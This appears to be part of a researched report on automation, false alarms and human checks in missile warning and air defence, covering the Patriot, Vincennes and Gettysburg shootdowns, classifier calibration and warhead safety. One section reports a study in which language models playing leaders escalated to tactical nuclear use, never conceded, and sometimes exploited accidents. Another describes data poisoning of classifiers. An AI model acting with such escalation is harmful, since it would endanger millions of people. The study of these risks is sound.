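The theory predicts that people back down because they find the threat more believable, but the MPs backed down more without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The survey did not test either explanation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarizes the results for a wider audience as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the results for the MPs, whose views matter most to policy.

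The public and the MPs also differed on accidents. The researchers think MPs may have more faith than the public that a country would test such a system before using it. If so, their faith is misplaced, because no test of practical length could show that false alarms were rare enough.

Even the clearest results come from people who read about a crisis and were told for certain that the system existed. A real government would have to decide whether Russia was bluffing about having switched it on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this doubt could weaken the threat. They also warn that their findings do "not at all suggest that states should adopt these systems", because automation could make nuclear use more likely and raises serious ethical questions. They advise preparing for adversaries who might be tempted to adopt them.

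The experiment measured whether people would give way, but not what they would do to protect themselves. A frightened government might disperse its aircraft to avoid losing them on the ground in an attack. In the scenario, deploying strike aircraft is one of the conditions for launch. If Russia's sensors wrongly registered the dispersal as the start of an attack, the precaution would trigger the launch, and no message from London could delay it.

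## What happened when automated air defences fired at the wrong aircraft?

No country has launched a nuclear missile because of a false alarm, but air defences have fired in response to false alarms several times. Investigators of those incidents could work out which conditions had been met, which checks were missing and how long the crew had to decide. People had some part in every decision described below, yet the missiles killed nearly 300 people aboard aircraft that posed no threat.

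### How an air defence classifies a track

An air-defence computer joins successive radar returns into a track, a running estimate of an object's position, speed, height and heading. It compares the track with stored profiles of threats. For example, a steep, very fast descent suggests a ballistic missile.

The system also sends out a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF), and it has several modes that can work in parallel. Mode 1 is an unencrypted military code, and Mode 4 is encrypted. Airliners reply in Mode 3, which military aircraft can also use.

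Let P mean that the track matches a threat profile, H that it is heading for something the battery defends, V that a valid friendly reply has arrived, and C that the crew chooses to fire. A typical rule is then

FIRE = P AND H AND (NOT V) AND C

"NOT V" is met when no reply arrives, just as one of Perimeter's conditions is met when its line to the General Staff is dead. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder therefore meets the condition, as an enemy missile does. A friendly aircraft with a working transponder may also meet it if the battery lacks the right codes.

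### Two aircraft taken for missiles

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's beam. Patriot was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, but it destroyed two friendly ones.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* report what US Central Command, which ran the war, found about the second.

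| | British Tornado, 22 March 2003 | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken for** | An anti-radiation missile | An Iraqi ballistic missile |
| **Conditions met** | Matching flight profile, course towards the battery, no IFF reply | Two batteries reported an incoming missile, and a command centre accepted the reports |
| **Missing check** | Mode 1 codes, and a direct link to battalion headquarters | Unclear, because the official summary did not explain the misidentification |
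| **Time to decide** | About one minute | Very short: the command centre "had to quickly launch" |
| **Who fired** | The battery's crew, in self-defence | The battery, after the command centre ordered it to "launch status" |
| **Deaths** | Pilot and navigator | Pilot |

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as a missile. The computer's profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because it covered many kinds from around the world. The investigators thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

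The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not use the procedure for returning without IFF. The battery could interrogate aircraft in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have replied in either mode.

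The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of the other aircraft around them. The inquiry thought this isolation might also explain the missing codes. If so, the late shipment weakened two checks, which is a common-cause failure.

The inquiry describes the battery as operating autonomously in the sense that it was cut off from headquarters, but the crew launched the missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command's own inquiry found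 the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when two Patriot batteries reported the jet as a missile. The second report would have looked to the command centre like confirmation of the first. But both came from the same type of system, so a single flaw in its radar or software could have caused both errors. Patriot screens had shown other missiles that did not exist, according to a CBS report cited in The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

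The last human decision in this case may have been to ready the launchers rather than to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes the battery as set to fire automatically, so that readying the launchers released the missiles. If that is right, officers may have thought they were only preparing to shoot.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. These counts give a measured base rate, which no nuclear warning system has.

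Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, which is a very low error rate. But those two were among the 11 targets it engaged, so 18 per cent of its decisions to fire were wrong. As Bayes' rule predicts, a small error rate makes a large share of those decisions wrong when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

The two kinds of alarm also deserve different levels of trust. Of the ten targets that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The only target it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to give an error rate, but the Board's summary mentions no real attack by an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every such alarm was false, however good the software was.

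Counting sorties also understates how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake. The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million per observation could have caused several shootdowns.

The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. In such attacks, most alarms are real and hesitation gets people killed. In Iraq, Patriot operated under the same protocol, but there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile. The Board recommended more operator control, better sharing of data between air defences, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted the military to fix Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

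### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft and controls missiles, had correctly recorded a normal commercial flight. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the system's recordings with what the crew believed.

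| | Aegis recording | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| **Height** | Climbing, and above 12,000 feet when the missiles were fired | 7,800 feet and descending |
| **Speed** | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| **IFF reply** | Mode III throughout | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |

The mistaken identification probably began with the controls of the IFF equipment. An operator selected the airliner's track at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but his equipment kept checking the area around Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian military, for IFF replies. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground there had sent a reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the ship. They recommended looking for a way to make the area being checked follow the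 selected track.

The reported descent is harder to explain. One sailor called out falling altitudes although the display at his own station showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The investigators also thought the sailor might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking.

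The reuse of a track number, recorded in the investigation's timeline, may also have confused the crew. The airliner first had track number 4474, which the system later gave to an aircraft 110 miles away. Shortly before the crew fired the missiles, one operator briefly called up that number. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner. Its height of 11,900 feet does not match the height they reported, so the similar speed may be a coincidence.

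Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and relied on his staff for information about aircraft. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to engage it, then turned the firing key himself.

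The airliner also seemed suspicious because it did not answer repeated radio warnings and the ship detected no radar signals that could identify it. The investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Past experience could also have misled the crew. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could reasonably expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so even a real F-14 would usually not have been attacking. The gun battle that morning made an attack more likely, by an unknown amount.

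The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, and members of his crew thought it was an airliner. His decision was easier because the aircraft's course would not bring it close to his ship. On the Vincennes, one officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft was still labelled an F-14.

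Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone had been decisive. He stressed that the aircraft had left a military airfield, was approaching the ship and had not answered.

If Crowe was right, the crew might have shot down the airliner even if they had read their displays better. Any flight from Bandar Abbas whose route crossed the ship's position could have met the conditions he listed if its pilot missed the warnings. The rule would then be much too broad, yet the investigation recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

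### The Gettysburg and its own jets

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the carrier's strike group. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

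Several checks had failed together. The ship's IFF equipment had recurring faults, and its Link 16 system, which shares aircraft positions between units, had repeatedly dropped out. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

The lack of an IFF reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the receiver is broken, but a crew can allow for this only if they are told about the fault. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

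The investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group and missed the planning for that night's air strikes. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

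It is unclear from TWZ's account whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles, or how strongly the system recommended firing. The known faults left the crew with poor information, which is different from a crew accepting a wrong output from the system.

### Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Tornado case fits this description, but bias is hard to separate from obedience here. The Defense Science Board found that operators were trained to trust Patriot's software, so a crew that accepted the software's classification was following its training.

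John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, studied its crews after the 2003 shootdowns. He argued that the Army had automated tasks without thinking enough about what operators would still have to do. They had to watch the system and step in on the rare occasions when it was wrong, which people do badly. He also criticised training built around routine drills, because crews need expertise to recognise a system's error in an unusual situation.

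Experiments support part of his argument. In a simulator study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave airline pilots a false automated warning of an engine fire. The pilots who responded to it shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 1999 that students using an imperfect automated aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. These studies show that the bias exists, but not how often a trained missile crew would give in to it.

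The shootdowns cannot settle that question either, because investigators examine the alarms that ended in a launch. Reports after the war described hundreds of false missile tracks on Patriot screens. If those reports are right, crews or later checks kept nearly all of them from leading to a death. Without a record of the alarms that crews rejected, the evidence from the two fatal cases shows little about how often operators catch mistakes.

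The Vincennes crew made a different error by trusting one another's spoken reports over the Aegis data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had used the data alone. Operators therefore need to know which source is reliable at a given moment, and a general rule to distrust their machines would be poor advice.

A little arithmetic shows when a human check helps. Suppose a system raises f false alarms per friendly flight, and the operator accepts a share h of them. Over N flights, the number of mistaken shots is

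N × f × h

For illustration, suppose f is 1 in 1,000. The 41,000 flights over Iraq would then produce 41 false alarms. An operator who accepted 5 per cent of them as real would fire at about two friendly aircraft, while one who accepted 95 per cent would fire at about 39. If the more careful operator also rejected one in ten real missiles, about one of the nine missiles would get through.

The value of h depends mostly on what information the operator has that the machine has not already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the computer's classification, an IFF check that the computer also used, and about one minute to decide, so their agreement with the machine added very little evidence. In 1979, SAC officers could compare NORAD's false attack warning with direct feeds from the sensors, and in 1983 Petrov could consider whether an American attack would begin with only five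 missiles.

A second person helps only if that person looks at a separate source. In the F/A-18 case, the two batteries and the command centre appeared to make separate judgements, but the command centre relied on the batteries' reports. On the Vincennes, the captain relied on an adviser who relied on a sailor, and none of them checked the altitude. In the Gettysburg case, according to Air Force Times, the strike group's staff got their first sign of serious trouble when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been labelled a missile.

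The operator also needs enough time to use the separate source. Phoning headquarters is of little help if the crew has only a minute to decide or no working line. The greater operator control that the Board recommended would have helped the Tornado only if the missile crew had also received the wider air picture, or permission to wait for the track to change.

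## Does machine learning make the conditions more reliable?

The Patriot computer that mistook a Tornado jet for a missile in 2003 used a threat profile that people had defined too broadly. Machine learning is another way to define one. Engineers give a program thousands of labelled examples, such as missile launches, forest fires and sunlit clouds, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output separates the launches from the rest. The trained program, called a classifier, gives each new reading a score, usually between 0 and 1. Somebody still has to choose the cut-off, the score above which the condition counts as true.

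### From a threshold to a score

A detector with a fixed threshold responds when a measured quantity, such as brightness, exceeds a set level. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates how one would perform on an infrared satellite in geostationary orbit. The designer decides how often random noise may trip the detector, here once in a million tests, and sets the threshold to match. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the threshold is about 4.75 standard deviations above the average.

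By this calculation, the signal from an intercontinental missile's plume is 780,000 times as strong as the noise, so the detector almost never misses one. The body of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, is much fainter. Its signal is 7.8 times as strong as the noise, and the detector picks it up 99.89 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold that made noise alarms 100 times rarer would raise the share of missed SR-71s from about 0.1 to 1.4 per cent.

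A missile is so bright that noise hardly matters. The troublesome false alarms come from other bright sources, which the one-in-a-million figure does not cover. The sunlight that set off a false alarm from a Soviet satellite in 1983 was a strong, real signal that would pass a test of brightness alone. Fire-detection satellites have the same problem. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), the programs in operational use look for spots warmer than their surroundings, then apply hand-written rules to discard sun glint and hot ground.

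A trained classifier can use more of the information in an image than a fixed threshold can. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) describes several ways to find plumes in satellite images. Clouds and plumes look much alike in visible light, so its fixed-threshold method adds a near-infrared band. Five trained classifiers judge each pixel separately by its mix of wavelengths, and two neural networks also use patterns across neighbouring pixels. One of the five classifiers treats every wavelength band as independent evidence, the same assumption that made the chance of matching false alarms from two warning systems seem "infinitesimal".

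### What better separation could buy

Agahi (2026) argues for using artificial intelligence in warning, with reservations, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Agahi points to software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. A program could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier ones, or check the sensors' readings for signs of a malfunction.

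A machine-learning classifier should be good at rejecting fires and reflections, which do not move like rockets. Test flights are harder to reject because their plumes are real. Only the flight path, the number of missiles or a prior notification distinguishes a test from an attack, and the classifier cannot tell them apart before it has that evidence.

The best measurements come from civilian satellites. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reported that false signals had so far kept fully automated detection of gas plumes out of operational use. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) described a system that uses a trained model to find candidate plumes and then scores each one against a physical model of how the gas would affect the light. The combination far outperformed machine learning alone. In two years of archived data,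 it found 157 methane sources that earlier searches had missed.

A missile-warning system might accept a classifier's detection only if the track was also consistent with the physics of rocket flight. This is promising because the two checks rely on different knowledge. Both would still use the same sensor data, so test data like that behind NORAD's 1979 false alarm could pass both.

Faster processing could also leave more time for checking, though it could not let radar detect a missile still below the horizon. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, each extra minute multiplies the chance of missing the deadline by e^(−1/3.5), or about 0.75. Software that saved one minute would reduce the number of alarms left unresolved at the deadline by about a quarter, if commanders used that minute for checking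 rather than deciding sooner.

Some planners hope to gain more time by predicting launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in "left of launch" operations, which try to foresee a missile launch or disable the missile beforehand. Predictions would have to rely on signs that also appear in exercises, such as launchers leaving their bases, so commanders would have more time but weaker evidence. If they used that time to attack the launchers, the other side would have a real attack to respond to.

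### No attack to learn from

Warning satellites have recorded the rocket plumes of many test flights and space launches, so engineers can use real data to train a classifier to recognise a launch. They have no real data from a mass nuclear attack, so anything the classifier learns about attacks has to come from simulation.

A simulated attack includes only what its designers thought of, such as the number of missiles, their timing and the enemy's jamming. If the same simulator produces both the training examples and the test, a high test score mainly shows that the classifier works on simulated data. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decision-making. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, the enemy jams radars and operators change the radar settings, so even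 when there is no attack, the data no longer resemble the training examples.

Rarity causes a second problem, because with one attack in a million days, a program that always answered "no attack" would be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Engineers deal with this by training the classifier on far more attacks than it would ever meet, but testing it on the same artificial mix gives badly misleading results. If half the test days contained an attack, 99.99 per cent of the warnings from the detector in the earlier illustration would be correct, instead of 1 per cent.

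The wildfire researchers face a milder form of this problem, since very few pixels in an image are burning. They measured their models' precision, the share of alarms that are correct, on test data that kept the full distribution of burning and non-burning pixels. Developers of missile warning systems can do the same for ordinary launches, but they would have to make up the proportion of attacks.

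### Confidence about unfamiliar things

A classifier gives a score to anything, including objects unlike all its training examples. Many classifiers compute a number z from the reading and convert it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score is 0.5 when z is 0, about 0.95 when z is 3, and about 0.998 when z is 6. In the simplest classifiers, z grows steadily with distance from the boundary between the two groups. A strange reading far out on the missile side therefore gets a score close to 1, even if the classifier was never trained on an example near it. The formula doesn't lower the score for unfamiliar readings, so designers have to add a separate test for them.

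Such errors persist in recent work on fire detection. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes a simulated satellite mission in which a neural network repeatedly mistook small groups of islands by day, and bright desert ground by night, for wildfires. The researchers traced the desert errors to the step that merges two image bands, particularly its dependence on one of them. A missile-warning program that combines data from several sensors could fail in the same way.

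Repeated passes over the desert filtered out all but the brightest false fire. That one is worrying because a source that stays bright will trigger the same sensor each time. A warning satellite can also observe repeatedly, but only for a few minutes, and checking a second observation with the same classifier adds little if the first error came from a gap in its training.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that rule-based systems also perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. But an engineer can read a hand-written rule and see what it leaves out, which is much harder with a neural network's millions of adjusted numbers.

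### Deceiving the classifier

An enemy planning a surprise attack may try to make the system miss it, while a third country hoping to set two others against each other might try to cause a false alarm. Simple thresholds are open to deception too, for example by a flare bright enough to exceed them.

Neural networks add two weaknesses. Horowitz and his co-authors describe false data designed to make a network misidentify it with high confidence, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the training examples so that the network learns the wrong thing. They wrote in 2019 that special training reduced the first weakness but nobody knew how to remove it. They judged these tools too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

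It is unclear how serious this would be for missile warning. An attacker can alter a digital image pixel by pixel, but would find it much harder to shape the infrared light that reaches a satellite from a rocket. The attacker would also need good knowledge of a secret classifier. Tampering with the data links or the training data would probably be easier, because it doesn't require imitating a rocket's plume. There seems to be no public measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often such deception works against a missile-warning sensor, so confident claims in either direction lack support.

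Deception can also bypass the sensors. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* reports Erin Dumbacher's argument in Foreign Affairs that a faked video could convince a leader that an enemy was about to strike. In Blair's account of NORAD's rule, strategic intelligence could supply half the evidence for an attack, so a convincing fake could have supplied half the evidence for a false alarm.

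### What a score of 99 per cent means

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency: of all the readings that score 0.9, nine in ten should be real. Even a calibrated score holds only for the mix of examples on which engineers calibrated it. Let t be the share of attacks in that mix and b the actual base rate. The correction is

actual odds = odds given by the score × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)]

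Suppose that half the training examples were attacks, so t is 0.5 and the last term is 1. A score of 0.99 appears to mean that the odds of an attack are 99 to 1. At the peacetime base rate of 1 in a million, the actual odds are about 1 to 10,000, and at the crisis rate of 1 in 10,000 they are about 1 to 100. An officer who read the score as "99 per cent certain" would greatly overestimate the chance of an attack in both cases.

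The classifier's score would have to exceed 0.9999999 in peacetime, or 0.99999 in a crisis, to meet the earlier example's 91 per cent threshold for launching. To show that readings taken when there is no attack score that high less than once in 10 million times, engineers would need about 30 million independent examples without a failure. Those examples would also have to resemble the readings the sensors will produce in use. No public test of a warning classifier appears to have checked its calibration at anything close to this level.

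People still choose b by judgement, as they did for older detectors, but this can be easy to miss when the screen shows a percentage.

### Asking a language model how to respond

A classifier that labels an exhaust plume only identifies what a sensor has detected. Choosing a response requires judging what an adversary intends, what each option would provoke and how much harm is acceptable. Different software would handle that choice, most likely a large language model, the kind used in chatbots.

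In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested how such models behave when they play national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

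In all 21 games at least one side used nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, posturing or demonstrations without using a weapon. Both sides did so in 95 per cent of games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* misreports this second figure at the start, saying that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95 per cent of scenarios, but describes it as signalling two paragraphs later. It also gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 79 per cent for tactical strikes, which is Gemini's figure in the paper.

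| Share of games in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used nuclear signalling or went further** | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threatened strategic strikes or went further** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances for each model, counting both sides of the self-play game. The bottom row therefore represents three cases, and only Gemini's was a deliberate choice. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the simulation's accident rule raised it to the maximum.

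That rule occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Its opponent was like a country that detects a mistaken launch and cannot tell it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and sometimes a model tried to exploit its own accident, reasoning that its rival would now think it more willing to take risks. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only increase escalation, and only once a game had reached the nuclear levels. This fair objection weakens any conclusion from the bottom row. It matters less for tactical use, which was common and which the models mostly seem to have chosen.

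GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. A president facing incoming missiles has far less time, so an adviser that grows more aggressive as time runs out would be a poor one to consult. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other details.

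No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, in 6.9 per cent of choices. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

These games did not test how models handle false alarms, since no model had to judge sensor data. They also had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Twenty-one games under one set of rules cannot establish what a model would advise in a real crisis, but the results are good evidence against assuming that a language model will default to caution.

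### What the warning systems use now

According to Agahi, the United States already uses semi-automated software to detect and track possible missile launches, and people interpret the results. The Northrop Grumman programme was still in development in 2024. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, has announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. None of this shows that NORAD now uses a trained classifier to determine what counts as a launch.

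Accounts differ on how quickly AI is entering nuclear systems. The New Republic infers from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the AI used in the 2026 campaign against Iran is on its way into the nuclear arsenal. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on some, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. Both accounts could be right, because a very large military budget can fund many contracts even for a low priority.

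Evidence about China and Russia is weaker. The published Chinese research on sensor fusion doesn't show what the military has installed. There is little public evidence that Russia's warning system uses trained classifiers, and Perimeter reportedly used fixed conditions. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the White House, describes each country's integration of AI into its military as a well-kept secret in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

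### Warning but not launch

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told the same programme that people who want no AI anywhere in nuclear command are "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to help early warning greatly, and would exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons. He recalls that when he proposed such an exclusion in 2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do otherwise.

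The division is sensible but limited. Payne's results support keeping language models away from the choice of a response, and the civilian satellite work suggests that classifiers can improve detection. But the president's order tends to follow the warning, so a wrong score early in the chain can largely determine the order. Dumbacher would therefore keep people in control of early warning too until engineers can prevent spoofing and "hallucination", in which language models invent false facts. Hallucination is a much greater danger with a model that writes summaries for officers than with a classifier that scores infrared images.

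Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Agahi hopes software will instead reduce the information load, since it could sift data faster than analysts can. NORAD held more threat conferences as it brought in more sensitive detectors, which gives some support to the worry about overload. Whether a new program reduces the load depends on how many alarms it removes for each one it adds.

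Agahi also thinks that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat. This is a reason to give a classifier more power to stop a warning than to confirm one. Suppose it can only veto reports from the existing sensors, and it rejects 90 per cent of their false alarms and 1 per cent of real attacks. False alarms would become ten times rarer, and the system would miss slightly more real attacks. If the same classifier could raise an alarm by itself, every island, desert or deception that fooled it would add a new way to satisfy the rule.

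## How can a trigger be designed so that its faults do not fire the weapon?

A launch rule applies only until the missile leaves its silo. The warhead has a separate firing rule, and American engineers have spent more than 60 years trying to ensure that crashes, fires and stray electricity cannot satisfy it.

Crews of early American bombers kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it into the bomb shortly before use, often in flight. A crash before then could set off the bomb's ordinary explosive but not a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, call this "the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety" in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*. But inserting a capsule took too long for a force that expected a surprise attack. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the material inside the weapon and had to rely on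 switches instead of physical separation.

Many of those switches turned when they received ordinary 28-volt power from the aircraft, which a loose wire could supply in a crash. Analysts assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and that a short circuit would disable the weapon. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* reports that when Sandia's engineers tested these assumptions in the late 1960s, they found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that impacts could force switches closed. The engineers kept the charred parts in a "burned board room" to show to managers and visiting officials.

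### Making "do not fire" the default

Sandia's new approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, puts the parts needed for a detonation behind a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A barrier with no opening would also prevent intentional detonation, so this one has a gate called a "strong link". It is a rugged mechanical switch that blocks energy until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, known as a unique signal.

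The pattern often has 24 steps, and each step is one of two kinds. If an accident produced pulses at random, like coin tosses, the chance of a match would be 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. Real faults are not random. A loose wire, for example, may make and break contact in a steady rhythm, so engineers also choose patterns that accidents are unlikely to produce. A wrong pattern locks most strong links permanently, so a fault cannot keep producing pulses until they match. According to Weaver, the weapon does not store the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it.

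Because no barrier survives every fire, designers add a "weak link", a part that the weapon needs in order to work but that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares the weak link to an ice-cream bar and the strong link to a steel lock, because the bar melts long before the lock softens. The weak link must sit close to the strong links. In the first generation it was sometimes not close enough, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a local hot spot could have damaged a strong link before the weak link failed.

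A further safeguard checks that the weapon is in flight. In a missile warhead described by Sandia Lab News (2013), an accelerometer closes its circuits only if the missile accelerates as it should during launch. A warhead in a burning truck would not accelerate that way. Such sensors protect bombs less well, because a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, explains that Sandia introduced the unique signal for this reason, as an "unambiguous indication of human intent".

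Weapons typically have two strong links with different patterns. In the first generation, one stood for the crew's intent and the other for the weapon's trajectory. Let I and T mean that these two links have received their patterns, and W that the weak link is intact. Leaving out the fuse, the warhead's rule is

DETONATE = I AND T AND W

I and T stay false unless the right signals arrive, and a fire makes W false.

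### The standard of 1968

Before 1968, American agencies disagreed about how to define the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Some counted only the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. One early Defense Department study described by Weaver assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

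In March 1968 Carl Walske, the chairman of the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits that the United States still essentially uses. They apply before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming. The chance that faults cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed

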